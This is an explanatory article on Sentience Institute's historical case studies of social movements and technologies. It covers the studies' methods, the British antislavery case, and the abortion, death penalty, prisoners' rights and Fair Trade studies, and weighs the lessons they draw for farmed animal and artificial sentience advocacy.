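# Sentience Institute's historical case studies of social movements and their lessons for animal and AI advocacy

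## The institute, its reports and how a case study is made

Sentience Institute is a US think tank that studies how societies come to give moral consideration to more kinds of beings. Between 2017 and 2021 it published case studies of five social movements and three technologies. Its researchers used them to advise people who campaign for farmed animals and, later, for artificial intelligence systems that might one day be able to suffer. The central concept is the moral circle, the boundary around the beings whose interests a person or a society takes into account. The institute's *Our Perspective* (2023) traces the idea to Lecky in 1869 and credits Singer with popularising it in 1981. The institute pictures the circle as a set of concentric rings, with full consideration at the centre and less towards the edge. It focuses mainly on society's circle, meaning the laws, policies and norms that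 protect different beings. Moral circle expansion means both the widening of the circle and the effort to widen it.

Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese, who both now use the surname Anthis, founded Sentience Institute in June 2017. They had worked at Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good with limited resources. The project split in two. One half kept the name and ran political initiatives in the German-speaking countries, and the other became Sentience Institute, with $60,000 from the foundation to fund it through the end of the year. Its launch announcement described its goal as a society that fully considers the interests of all sentient beings, whatever their species or the material they are made of. The founders started with farmed animals, where campaigns against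 cages for hens were winning and large donors wanted research on strategy. In late 2020, according to its 2021 review, the institute added a second focus, artificial sentience, which is the capacity of an artificial system, if any has it, to feel things as good or bad.

The institute turned to history because its founders' question is hard to test by experiment. A charity can test two leaflets against each other, but as Reese told VICE in December 2017, nobody can run a randomised trial on two whole societies. The institute studied past movements and technologies instead, though its researchers have mostly acknowledged that these are a poor substitute in some respects.

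### The eight studies

The founders wrote the first movement study, *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017). They asked what led Britain to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and what campaigners against animal farming could learn from it. Jamie Harris, a researcher at the institute, wrote the other four: *Social Movement Lessons From the US Anti-Abortion Movement* (November 2019), *Social Movement Lessons from the US Anti-Death Penalty Movement* (May 2020), a shorter study of the US prisoners' rights movement, and *Social Movement Lessons from the Fair Trade Movement* (April 2021).

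J. Mohorčich, a political scientist who was then a research fellow at the institute, wrote the three technology studies to help the makers and supporters of "clean meat", which is meat grown from animal cells without raising an animal. *What Can Nuclear Power Teach us about the Institutional Adoption of Clean meat?* (Mohorčich, 2017), the first of the three, was published in November 2017 and sets out to explain why France adopted nuclear power so much more fully than other rich countries did. It is a study of how a technology spread, and anti-nuclear protesters appear only as one of the obstacles, which proved larger in the United States than in France. Sentience Institute published Mohorčich's study of genetically modified food in June 2018 and revised it a year later. *What Can Biofuel Commercialization Teach us about Scale, Failure, and Success in Biotechnology?* (Mohorčich, 2019) follows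 four biofuel companies.

The work on genetically modified food also led to a paper in the journal *Appetite*, which Anthis (2019), in *Cell-Cultured Meat*, presented as a peer-reviewed proof of concept for the whole line of research. That is generous, since the journal's reviewers judged one technology case and none of the movement studies. A month later, Jacy Reese Anthis (2019), in *Technology Case Studies Update*, reported that the institute had no immediate plans for more such technology studies. Anthis thought that the most useful cases were done and that future work should start from a specific question and collect evidence on it from many technologies.

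The institute also relies on a study of environmentalism that is not in this list, by Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that assesses animal charities. In its launch announcement, the institute had promised case studies of antislavery and environmentalism, but by mid-2021 it had written only the one on antislavery.

### Choosing a movement

The first step is to choose a movement similar to those the lessons are meant to inform. If the movements are too different, a tactic may look effective in one for reasons that do not apply to the other. *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (Harris, 2021) lists nine features that make a movement more or less comparable to the farmed animal movement and to future campaigns for sentient AI.

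Of the nine features, Harris treats who leads the movement as especially important. An ally-led movement is run mainly by people other than those it is meant to benefit. The farmed animal movement is necessarily ally-led, and so is the anti-abortion movement, on its own understanding of whom it is protecting. The US civil rights movement is the standard counterexample. It does well on another feature, since it had a clear group of intended beneficiaries, which a movement such as anti-globalisation lacks. But Black Americans marched, boycotted and went to jail for their own cause, which farmed animals cannot do. This is the main reason the institute left civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence off its list of priorities for study, although campaigners cite these movements more readily than almost any others.

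Harris illustrates the danger with Extinction Rebellion, the environmental protest group. Its co-founder Roger Hallam claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months, and the group's handbook cited the suffragettes and the civil rights movement as precedents. After three years of intermittent mass protest, the group had arguably met one of its three goals. Harris suggests that it may have taken its strategy from movements led by the people they aimed to benefit, while environmentalism depends on allies. This is plausible, but it is an inference from a single case, and a climate campaign might fall short for many other reasons.

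The remaining features include how recent a movement is, since recent events make better evidence than distant ones. A movement is a closer match if it has modest power and resources, like Fair Trade rather than feminism, or if its beneficiaries differ greatly from the people it has to persuade, as in wildlife preservation. Another feature is whether the harm is part of daily life. People buy coffee and meat every week, whereas executions are rare and remote. A campaign for something unprecedented differs from one to restore an earlier state of affairs, as opponents of abortion want to do. Harris also considers where in the world a movement operates and whether it seeks control of a territory, as Irish nationalism did.

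No movement meets every criterion. Harris's examples of poor matches include British antislavery (too long ago), the anti-death-penalty movement (too far from daily life) and the anti-abortion movement (aimed at a return to the past), but the institute studied all three. The prisoners' rights movement doesn't meet even the criterion on leadership, because prisoners did much of the campaigning and litigation themselves. The institute kept that report short and advised readers to prioritize the others. The choice of movement also depends on practical matters such as how much evidence survives, and Harris calls it a subjective weighing of many factors.

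Harris published the nine features in June 2021, after all five movement studies were finished, and they partly describe choices already made. In 2017 Anthis and Anthis gave simpler reasons for starting with antislavery. Slavery and animal farming both treat sentient beings as property, and the antislavery movement is well documented and was among the first of its kind to succeed. Its members also pressed for milder treatment of enslaved people, both for their immediate relief and as a step towards ending slavery, and welfare reforms are likewise a large part of farmed animal advocacy.

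### Sources, chronology and causes

After choosing a movement, the researcher reads what historians and social scientists have written about it. The institute relies on these secondary sources because archival work would take far longer, and uses primary documents only to fill gaps. The antislavery report relies heavily on one recent general history, *Bury the Chains*, supplemented and checked against several other long histories and some contemporary material. Kelly Anthis consulted the parliamentary records directly, since historians had not always asked the questions that interest an animal advocate. For the later reports, Harris asked some of the academics cited in them to comment or check the citations. David Garrow and Linda Greenhouse, both well-known writers on the Supreme Court's abortion rulings, were among those who did so for the abortion study.

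The report then gives a condensed chronology of events and, in a separate section, lists "strategic implications", the institute's term for claims about what works in advocacy that the case supports. The order of events in the chronology does not imply cause unless this is stated. For example, a sentence on a new law may come before one on changed habits without implying that the law changed them. Harris says the separation lets readers draw conclusions from the facts that suit their own country and see what evidence each claim rests on. The separation was looser at the start, and the antislavery report discusses causes in both parts.

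A strategic implication is what one case suggests before anyone has weighed it against other evidence, so it is weaker than a recommendation. The institute publishes implications that its own staff may disagree with, because it thinks that publishing only those they agree with would mislead readers. The researchers have expectations, for instance that welfare reforms build momentum for further change more than they breed complacency. They do not set these hypotheses out formally beforehand, because each case bears on so many questions. As a result, outsiders cannot tell which findings the researchers predicted and which they noticed afterwards, and the latter deserve less trust.

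In its reports, the institute tries to establish that a factor probably contributed to an outcome, without estimating how much. Harris explains that the search for evidence would take too long and that nobody can rerun history with one factor removed. The researchers do sometimes consider what would have happened otherwise. The antislavery report, for example, cites a historian's estimate that the 1833 act would have passed even without the electoral reform that preceded it. When the effect of a particular tactic is unclear, Harris treats the movement's overall success as weak evidence for the methods it used, and its failure as weak evidence against them.

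Harris judges a movement's success first by changes in behaviour, law and legal precedent, the most direct signs that the intended beneficiaries are better off, and then by shifts in values and public opinion, which may matter more in the long run. Some of the direct signs are better evidence than others. A ban on executions, if enforced, plainly keeps prisoners alive, but further research is needed to know whether buying certified coffee does much for a poor farmer.

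### How this differs from academic history and sociology

Scholars have written about social movements for decades, so the institute asked whether its own reports added anything. Harris (2019), in *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature*, compared them with a range of other books and papers and found the clearest difference in their aims. Historians want to understand the past and are often reluctant to draw lessons for the present. Sociologists mostly want to build and refine theory. The institute wants to know which tactics work, and it includes only the history relevant to that question. More than a third of the 41,000-word antislavery report covers lessons and comparisons with animal farming.

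The institute, like comparative sociologists, prefers subjects that others have already covered well, whereas historians look for subjects that lack archival research.

Harris's main complaint is about how scholars treat causes. Historians do discuss them, and have written whole books on the origins of the First World War, but Harris thinks they often rely on narrative to support a causal claim without weighing the evidence for it. Harris's example is Hal Rothman's history of American environmentalism, which attributes the movement's rise to post-war prosperity but offers little direct evidence. Sociologists more often explain why people join a movement than why it succeeds. Harris allows for exceptions. William Gamson studied which attributes were associated with success in a sample of US organisations, and Felix Kolb examined the mechanisms by which protest affects policy. Practical guides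 such as Saul Alinsky's *Rules for Radicals* share the institute's purpose, but Harris finds their historical evidence too thin for strong causal claims.

Harris wrote this comparison of the institute's work with everyone else's while employed there, and a co-founder edited it. Harris acknowledged that the reading was unsystematic, and put average confidence in the descriptions at about 78% for historians and 70% for sociologists. Readers can easily confirm the differences in aim and format by opening the reports, but the claim that the institute handles causes better is more doubtful. A historian who argues that prosperity mattered more than any single campaign is trying to rank causes, which the institute declines to do. The institute also distrusts historians' explanations but depends on their books for its facts, which historians selected with some explanation in mind.

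### One case and many

A single history cannot show what made a movement succeed, however careful the researcher, because any of the movement's many features might explain the one result. The institute acknowledges this in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (Harris, 2021), which repeats a passage from earlier work saying that one case can suggest tactics and sharpen intuition but should carry little weight, since the same cause may work differently elsewhere. The institute therefore looks for patterns that recur across different movements in different settings. Advocates may be able to rely on such patterns even though each instance is uncertain.

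The anti-death-penalty study shows how a lesson from one case should be tested against another. The anti-abortion study had suggested that close alignment with the leaders of an established organisation can bring a movement large resources. Harris looked for the same effect in the anti-death-penalty movement and found that formal alignment with religious leaders may bring little real support, which casts doubt on the earlier lesson.

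Repetition helps only if there are enough cases and they are reasonably independent. Anthis and Anthis point out that other countries' campaigns against slavery add less evidence than their number suggests, because people in those countries knew of the British campaign and sometimes learned from it directly. In the technology studies, Anthis found only a little overlap among the lessons, since biofuels failed before they became cheap enough to compete, while the other two technologies met trouble later. Anthis acknowledged that this limits how robust the findings are.

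The institute had only five movement studies of its own, so it also drew on others, including those of Animal Charity Evaluators. That organisation began a programme of social movement research in 2014 and published four studies, on children's rights, fat activism, environmentalism and the British campaign against the slave trade. Its *Social Movement Analysis* explains that it chose environmentalism because ecosystems, like farmed animals, need allies to speak for them, and because both movements ask a good deal of consumers. These reasons are close to Harris's later criteria.

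Animal Charity Evaluators closed the programme while setting its priorities for 2018, explaining that the studies varied in quality and that it lacked the resources to improve them. Research interns had written each one, usually within three months, and some had complained that a part-time internship of that length was too short. When they left, nobody remained to revise the work or build on the experience. The organisation thought it should have consulted more experts, made better use of existing scholarship and chosen its subjects more strategically. It dropped its plan to draw the four studies together, but still held that studying other movements might be vital to animal advocacy. It now warns on its archive page that the project no longer represents the quality of its current research. Harris nonetheless drew on the environmentalism study in 2021, including for evidence on recycling.

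## The British antislavery study

In 1787 British ships dominated the trade in enslaved Africans, and the few Britons who wanted to end slavery were seen as eccentrics. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, which the institute calls abolition. In 1833 it passed the act that ended slavery itself in most of the empire, which the institute calls emancipation. Anthis and Anthis looked for things campaigners did in those years that might have made a difference, and drew about forty pieces of advice for opponents of animal farming, of which four are the most important.

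### From the 1787 committee to emancipation

British Quakers petitioned the House of Commons against the slave trade in 1783. Members praised the petition but did not act on it. In 1787 the Quakers joined with Anglicans, whom politicians took more seriously, to form the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Thomas Clarkson travelled the country collecting evidence and helping to set up local committees, while William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament. Almost all the London campaigners wanted slavery itself to end, but they attacked only the trade, because a ban on slavery would have overridden colonial legislatures and property rights. They expected slavery to shrink, or at least grow milder, once planters could no longer buy replacements for the people they worked to death.

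The campaign grew quickly. In Manchester, which sold cloth to the slave ships, about one person in five signed a petition. In 1792 alone Parliament received 519 petitions with 390,000 signatures, more than the number of voters, since only about 5% of citizens could vote for the Commons. After the Commons rejected abolition in 1791, women, who could neither vote nor sign petitions, started a boycott of West Indian sugar. Clarkson counted 300,000 people refusing it, and the true number may have reached half a million, or roughly 4–6% of the population. Sales of sugar from the colonies fell by a third to a half.

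The Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade from 1796, but the Lords delayed the measure until the session ended. War with revolutionary France followed, and the government restricted public meetings so tightly that the campaign nearly stopped. An abolition bill failed by four votes in 1796, apparently because several supporters were at the opera.

In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen suggested a less direct route, a bill to stop Britons from supplying enslaved people to France and its allies. Abolitionists let the bill be seen as a war measure, and Wilberforce stayed silent in the Commons debate. Historians variously estimate that the resulting Foreign Slave Trade Act cut off between a quarter and three quarters of the British slave trade. A year later Parliament banned the trade outright.

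Slavery did not die out as the campaigners had hoped. In 1823 the remaining members of the first committee and a new generation of campaigners founded a society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery. The Commons agreed to reforms that included a day of rest on Sundays, the right to marry and limits on whipping, but it left enforcement to the colonial legislatures, which did almost nothing. Elizabeth Heyrick, a former teacher, published a pamphlet in 1824 demanding immediate emancipation, and some women's societies adopted the demand years before the men did. At the end of 1831 enslaved people in Jamaica rose up and burned more than two hundred plantations. Electoral reform followed in 1832, and one adult in seven signed a petition for emancipation. The 1833 act gave slave owners compensation worth about 40% of the national budget. It also forced the people it freed to work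 unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

### Political campaigns before consumer change

Anthis and Anthis advise animal advocates to put institutional tactics, which aim at laws and policies, ahead of individual tactics, which aim at what people buy. Their main evidence is the sugar boycott, which only about one Briton in twenty joined even at its peak. It declined once the uprising in the French colony of St Domingue, now Haiti, cut the world's supply and drove up the price of sugar from everywhere else. They also think the boycott's limited success depended on conditions that don't apply to veganism. It was brief, and it concerned a single luxury that the rich consumed most. The women behind it had few other political outlets, so it drew little effort away from Parliament. A later American attempt to avoid everything made by slave labour won far less support, and leaders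 who had backed it gave it up.

*Abolition Then and Now* (Wrenn 2014) covers some of the same episodes, mostly from the American side, but its advice is nearly the opposite. Wrenn follows the legal scholar Gary Francione, who holds that welfare laws reinforce animals' status as property and make the public more comfortable with using them. On this view, advocates should promote veganism, even though giving up many foods and habits is much more difficult than joining the sugar boycott, which a Briton could do just by switching to sugar from India.

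The British case can't settle this. The boycott peaked in 1792, when 390,000 people signed petitions, and nobody knows how many of them first took an interest in the cause by giving up sugar. The evidence does favour tying a boycott to a political campaign, as the British did. Anthis and Anthis also advise asking people to stop eating animals rather than to go vegan, since a single product makes a clearer symbol, as sugar did. That parallel is looser, because meat is the main product of animal farming, while sugar was only one of several slave-grown goods.

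### One large reform and its modern equivalent

The next recommendation, modeled on the ban on the slave trade, is to run a major legislative campaign for a measure that would greatly shrink the industry but that the public would accept more readily than ending it entirely.

It is hard to find an equivalent. The Caribbean colonies needed imports because enslaved people there died faster than they had children. Animal farming breeds nearly all its own animals, so there is no outside supply to cut off. Anthis and Anthis consider several substitutes:

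- A minimum amount of space for every farmed animal, scaled to body size, could cover fish and meat chickens, which make up the vast majority.
- Limits on the size of farms or slaughterhouses, or a ban on building new slaughterhouses, would restrict the industry's growth.
- A ban on large "concentrated animal feeding operations" would probably hurt the industry more than the trade ban hurt slavery, since these hold about 99% of farmed birds in the United States. It would also be harder to pass.
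- A ban on slaughterhouses might qualify too, extreme as it sounds, because people in 1807 expected the trade ban to end most slavery in time.

Sentience Institute suspects that removing a whole part of animal agriculture, such as cages or egg farming, works better than making all of it slightly less harsh. It is wary of reforms such as slower-growing chickens, which could increase the number of animals farmed.

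However, the committee chose its target to avoid obstacles posed by colonial self-government and property law. Anthis and Anthis grant that these obstacles are mostly weaker today, so modern campaigners might be able to aim higher. The history therefore supports choosing a target based on current legal obstacles, rather than a general rule in favour of middle-sized targets. The committee also misjudged what its reform would do. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell by only about 14% between the abolition of the slave trade and emancipation, and it took a second campaign to free those still enslaved.

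Anthis and Anthis conclude from the 1806 act that if moral argument stalls, advocates can try to shrink animal agriculture through laws on water use, waste or feed subsidies. The act is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the Commons had already voted for immediate abolition in 1804, by 124 to 49.

### When partial reforms build momentum

Incremental reforms improve conditions but leave animal farming in place, and advocates have long disagreed about whether they lead to further change or make the public complacent. Anthis and Anthis think further change is more likely, at least if advocates present the reform as a step towards ending the institution and don't exaggerate how much it helps the victims, and if the industry fails to carry it out fully.

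The evidence comes from two episodes. In 1788 Parliament limited the number of people a slave ship could carry, and the committee worried that this would make the trade look acceptable. Four years later there were five times as many petitions against the trade as in 1788, and Anthis and Anthis found no sign that anyone had used the act to argue that the trade was now humane. The second episode is the set of reforms that began in 1823. In 1833 Edward Stanley, the Colonial Secretary, told the Commons that these had gone "unheeded and disregarded" by the colonial legislatures. Anthis and Anthis believe that this defiance led moderates, who had hoped to improve slavery, to support ending it.

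The conditions mostly describe what happened to be true of these reforms, especially the later ones. The industry didn't obey the reforms in either episode, so nobody can tell from them what a well-enforced reform would have done. The third condition is uncomfortable for advocates because it implies that the reforms most useful to the cause are those that do the least for animals. Anthis and Anthis leave open whether groups should work on enforcement at all.

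The first condition also has a historical problem. Anthis and Anthis write that people widely understood the trade ban as a route to ending slavery. But in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that the vast majority of abolitionists did not talk about the ban as a first step towards emancipation, and that many did not think of it that way. If so, the most important partial reform in this history passed without the framing that Anthis and Anthis recommend. The lack of that framing might also help explain why the movement then said little about emancipation until 1823.

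Some modern campaigns fail the second condition. The group behind a 2016 Massachusetts measure against cages and crates used pictures of healthy animals in sunny fields and the slogan "Prevent Animal Cruelty", which Anthis and Anthis criticise. Harris later recommended more generally that the movement guard against unintended consequences from incremental tactics.

### Starting before a majority agrees, and the slaughterhouse poll

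When the committee first met, hardly anyone discussed ending slavery. Anthis and Anthis conclude that a campaign can begin while its goal still sounds absurd, and that supporters need not first give up the prejudice behind the practice they oppose, or even stop taking part in it. For example, Wilberforce once chaired a dinner at which the African and Asian guests ate behind a screen, and many of the Manchester petitioners earned their wages from slave-grown cotton.

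They also argue that farmed animals may already have at least as much public support as enslaved people had in 1787. They base this largely on the institute's own poll. Jacy Reese Anthis (2017), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, reported the answers of 1,094 US adults, in a sample balanced to match the census. Of those with an opinion, 47.4% agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses", 48.9% supported a ban on factory farming and 32.5% supported a ban on all animal farming. The institute had predicted that between 15% and 42% would agree with the slaughterhouse statement.

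The same survey gave reasons for doubt. In it, 97.5% of respondents agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do, which is hard to reconcile with banning the places that produce it. The questions also came in a fixed order, so respondents reached the bans after answering questions about their discomfort with the food industry, animals' capacity for pain and the importance of factory farming as a social issue.

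Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray, who ran a regular food survey at Oklahoma State University, thought the result seemed outrageous, so they asked the question themselves in 2018 and also got 47%. When they then asked the supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are killed and that there would be no meat without them, 27.1% said they had not. Excluding those people, support was 34%. Neil Dullaghan, in Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, suspects that even more had misunderstood, since few people like to admit it.

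According to Our World in Data, the institute has repeated its survey five times since 2017, most recently in 2025. Two of the later rounds gave 44.8% and 49.1%. People reliably give this answer to the question, but repeating it can't show what they mean, so in 2022 Rethink Priorities asked in a different way. It described a proposal in Congress to make slaughterhouses illegal, explained what slaughterhouses are and gave a short argument on each side. In a survey of 700 people, support was 20.4%, and only 7.9% among those who also had to explain their answer. In a second survey, of 2,698 people, 15.7% were in favour and 67.7% against.

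These figures also have limits. The first survey had wide margins of error, and the argument for the ban was a blunt claim that killing animals is wrong. They are still a better guide than the 47% to how a real campaign would begin, because voters would hear from the other side in a real campaign.

The historical claim still holds, since abolitionists clearly did start without a majority. But the reassuring comparison with 1787 fails because nobody polled Britons then. The only measure of their opinion is the petitions, which asked people to publicly sign a demand. Agreeing with a statement in an anonymous survey takes much less commitment.

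### Comparing enslaved people with farmed animals

All four lessons depend on the two cases being similar enough, and Anthis and Anthis discuss at length how they differ. Farmed animals cannot organise a revolt or speak for themselves, whereas Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a bestselling autobiography in 1789 and toured Britain to talk about it. The nearest substitute Anthis and Anthis suggest is for advocates to make a few rescued animals famous. Wrenn adds that centuries of breeding have left many animals docile and unable to live without human care, though slaveholding societies also did much to silence the people they enslaved, for instance by banning their education.

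Another difference is that sugar can be produced without slavery and taste the same, while meat requires killing animals until good substitutes exist. Most people in rich countries also eat animal products several times a day, whereas slavery was an ocean away from the British public. Animal advocates do have some advantages, including video and an opposing industry that matters less to the economy. Slavery may have provided about 5% of British national income, while all of US agriculture, including crops, accounts for 0.7% of GDP.

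Anthis and Anthis consider carefully whether to compare animals with enslaved people at all. Defenders of slavery constantly likened Black people to animals, and most people still rank animals far below humans, so a comparison meant to raise the standing of animals can degrade Black people instead. It can also alienate the descendants of enslaved people, particularly when the speaker is white. Anthis and Anthis claim only that both groups are sentient and became property, and say that their purpose is to learn about strategy.

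Others have objected more strongly to such analogies. Wrenn cites the political scientist Claire Jean Kim, who accepts that they have some force but finds that they often lack sensitivity and drive away possible allies. When the animal rights group PETA sued on behalf of captive orcas under the constitutional amendment that ended American slavery, the activist Elaine Brown called the case "beyond insulting". She pointed out that denying Black people's humanity was part of slavery. Marjorie Spiegel, who wrote a book on the comparison, replies that it offends only those who already look down on animals. That may answer the philosophical objection, but it doesn't help campaigners who lose listeners by making the comparison.

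Anthis and Anthis are careful in their introduction, but not throughout the study. When weighing how much it matters that animals can't rebel, they remark that revolts made slavery less stable and that disease outbreaks do the same for animal farming. This is defensible as a point about costs, but it likens people fighting for their freedom to livestock disease, which is close to the kind of comparison they warn against.

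### Historians on why slavery ended

Harris's review for Faunalytics, a nonprofit that does research for animal advocates, is titled *What Can British Anti-Slavery Teach Us About Animal Advocacy?* It praises the study as thorough but notes that the study mainly records which tactics accompanied success and makes no rigorous attempt to compare their importance. The choice of sources adds to this problem. Anthis and Anthis rely most on Adam Hochschild's *Bury the Chains*, which tells the story through the campaigners and rebels who fought slavery, and starting from such a book naturally leads to the conclusion that campaigning mattered.

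Economic historians have argued for decades about why Britain abolished slavery. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that Britain gave it up once the West Indian economy was in decline and industrial capitalism no longer depended on it. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving, so abolition went against Britain's material interests. If Williams was right, animal advocates should put their money into meat substitutes and expect political change to follow. On Drescher's account, persuasion could matter far more.

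Anthis and Anthis use evidence from both sides of the debate over whether slavery was in economic decline, without choosing a side. They quote Drescher's judgement that slavery mattered more to the British economy around 1800 than at any time before or after. Yet their advice to act when an industry's economic case is weak assumes that the slave trade was in trouble by 1807. One MP at the time estimated that West Indian net income had halved in ten years. Brown is closer to Drescher, at least on the movement's beginnings, which Brown places at the height of the trade. The movement could have begun in a boom and won in a slump, but then the slump would explain part of the success that the study attributes to tactics.

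Brown's own explanation is harder to turn into advice. According to Brown, many Britons disliked slavery well before the 1780s and did nothing about it, much as people today know that eating animals is cruel and eat them anyway. The American Revolution changed this by dividing the political elite, so that each side found it useful to blame the other for slavery. Brown doubts that abolition would have become a political issue in the same way otherwise, and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. Anthis and Anthis discuss the loss of the American colonies, but the lesson they draw is to campaign where an industry has recently shrunk, which misses the quarrel that Brown considers decisive. Advocates can't arrange such a quarrel, though a movement might prepare to exploit one.

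It is also uncertain how much the slave revolts contributed. Anthis and Anthis doubt that the failed ones did much to bring about abolition or emancipation. They also report that in 1832 senior officials, including the naval commander in the West Indies, warned that Britain might lose its colonies unless it freed the enslaved, and they think such warnings may have been decisive. In its own study of the movement, Animal Charity Evaluators judged that the Demerara uprising of the 1820s eventually made British opinion more favourable to emancipation. The more the revolts mattered, the less the case applies to a movement whose beneficiaries cannot rebel. Anthis and Anthis suggest that small reforms that raise the industry's costs may be the closest equivalent.

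Political calculation also helped shape the final settlement. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whom Anthis and Anthis cite, argues that the aristocracy gave its decisive support in 1833 to placate the public and protect interests it cared about more. By then the West Indian lobby had almost given up on keeping slavery and was fighting for compensation, which it got. Paying owners on that scale may have made the act acceptable to a Parliament that took property so seriously. Anthis and Anthis offer roughly forty pieces of advice, but none mentions the obvious parallel of buying out livestock farmers.

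## The studies of abortion, the death penalty, prisons, Fair Trade and new technologies

The campaign against slavery won, so its tactics look good in hindsight. Harris began the next study, of the US anti-abortion movement from 1966 to 2019, expecting to learn from failure, whereas most earlier researchers had studied successes. At the outset, Harris believed that opponents of abortion had mostly missed their goals and that animal advocates should generally avoid their methods. Harris examines how far the movement succeeded and why, but not whether its aims were right.

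### Abortion before and after *Roe v. Wade*

In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion, which undid the anti-abortion movement's earlier victories in the states. The movement spent the next decade trying and failing to amend the Constitution. It had more success with smaller measures. The Hyde Amendment of 1976 cut off most federal funding for abortions, and NARAL, an abortion rights group, counted 932 state restrictions enacted between 1995 and 2016. The number of abortions per 1,000 births fell from 1993 onwards, but Harris couldn't tell how much the movement contributed to the decline.

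Public opinion barely moved between 1975 and 2019, with the share of Americans in Gallup's polls who wanted abortion to be legal in all circumstances going from 22% to 25%. Harris counts this as a partial success for the anti-abortion movement, because Americans became much more liberal about premarital sex and birth control over the same decades. The effect still seemed small after years of leaflets, books and films, so Harris ranks persuasion below tactics aimed at institutions. Americans United for Life, which began by making the public case against abortion, turned to legal work soon after *Roe*. There is also indirect evidence that activists who approach women outside clinics make them less sympathetic. None of this evidence is strong. Abortion rights groups were campaigning too, and two effective campaigns could cancel each other out and leave the polls flat.

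The evidence on court rulings is better. Harris cites the political scientists Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki, who compared surveys from just before and just after *Roe*. Catholics and non-white respondents were already more opposed to abortion than others, and the gap widened among those who had heard of the ruling. The 168 people who had heard nothing about it gave much the same answers as people had the year before. Abortions did not jump after *Roe* either. They rose by 27% from 1972 to 1973, compared with 149% from 1970 to 1971, after a few states had legalised them. Harris concludes that a prominent legal change without popular support may do little to change behaviour and may give its opponents momentum. The support of politicians and judges seems to matter more than public opinion for getting laws passed.

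The Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe* in June 2022 tested both conclusions. In Gallup polls from 1989 to the time of Harris's study, support for overturning it had never exceeded 36%. Donald Trump had appointed three of the five justices who voted to overturn it, after promising in his 2016 campaign to choose judges who would. Harris was right that politicians and judges were important, but the initial belief that the movement had mostly failed now looks wrong.

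A backlash followed too, this time against the anti-abortion movement. Abortion rights won all seven state ballot votes in 2022 and 2023, even in conservative Kansas and Kentucky, and won in seven of the ten states that voted in November 2024. In Florida, one of the three states where they lost, 57% voted for abortion rights but the measure needed 60%.

Harris had also found that restrictive laws reduce abortions, though perhaps only slightly. More than a dozen states banned nearly all abortions after the ruling, yet the national total passed a million in 2023, the highest in over a decade. Many women travelled to other states or received pills by post. The bans may still have prevented abortions among women who could do neither, but the national total isn't enough to tell.

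Harris also uses the abortion pill as an example of a successful boycott. In the 1990s, opponents threatened to boycott every product of any company that sold the pill, which Harris guesses delayed its arrival in the United States by about five years. Harris suggests a similar threat against any company that plans to farm octopuses. But a small firm with no other products to boycott eventually brought the pill to market, and by 2023 medication accounted for more than 60% of US abortions.

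### The death penalty and the backlash to a court victory

Harris expected to find failure in the anti-death-penalty movement as well. The United States still executes people, while 105 other countries have abolished the practice. For much of the twentieth century, though, the American movement seemed to be winning. Executions fell from 199 in 1935 to none by the late 1960s. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down existing death penalty laws, largely because juries applied them arbitrarily.

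After the 1972 victory in *Furman*, thirty-five states passed new death penalty laws, and in 1976 the Court accepted the revised approach. Harris's main lesson is that a narrow focus on litigation can discourage the growth of a grassroots movement, which might achieve more in the long run. In 1972 there was no such movement to defend the ruling. Gallup found support for the death penalty at 50% that spring, 57% in November and 80% by 1994. However, support had been rising since 1966, when it was 42%, as had crime, so *Furman* may have sped up the backlash but didn't start the trend.

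In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law. The code took no position on whether to keep the death penalty, but it listed circumstances that should count for or against a death sentence in states that kept it. After *Furman*, state legislators adapted this list to show that their new death penalty laws were no longer arbitrary, and the Court agreed. Rules meant to restrain executions had helped make them lawful again, and the institute withdrew that part of the code in 2009. Animal advocates who help write detailed slaughter standards run a similar risk, since a company can cite its compliance as proof that nothing more is needed.

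Harris's other main finding is that legislatures can act without public support, as European governments did repeatedly. France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when most French people wanted to keep it. Michigan has had no death penalty since 1846, although many polls in the late twentieth century found majorities in favor of bringing it back.

Other American examples are less encouraging. Eight states abolished the death penalty in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and later restored it, often after a notorious crime or a lynching. Arizona's voters abolished it by 152 votes and restored it by a much larger margin. A law passed without public support seems to need some protection from reversal during the next public scare. European parliaments had more of this protection than American states where voters could reverse the decision themselves.

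Since Harris's study appeared in May 2020, public support for the death penalty in the United States has fallen while executions have risen. Gallup put support at 52% in October 2025, the lowest in about fifty years, and juries now pass only a couple of dozen death sentences a year, compared with more than 300 in the mid-1990s. The country carried out 47 executions in 2025, the most since 2009, including 19 in Florida. This fits Harris's view that politicians matter more than the public, but a governor who can act against public opinion can speed up executions as easily as stop them.

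### Prisoners' rights in the courts

Harris's short study of the prisoners' rights movement describes a campaign that won a great deal in court. In 1964 the Supreme Court sided with a Muslim prisoner whose jailers had denied him the chance to worship. A year later, according to two legal scholars Harris cites, a federal court in Arkansas became the first in the country to order a prison to change its conditions. Within a decade, courts had issued comprehensive orders against prisons in 25 states and against the whole prison system in five. Prisoners filed more than 11,000 petitions in the year to June 1979, over five times as many as in 1970.

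Politicians also expanded imprisonment over the same period. Every state passed at least one mandatory sentencing law between 1975 and 1985, and the number of people incarcerated doubled in the 1980s. By 2014, 44 states had "supermax" prisons, which hold everyone in solitary confinement. Courts have required minimum standards for solitary confinement, but no federal court has found these prisons unconstitutional.

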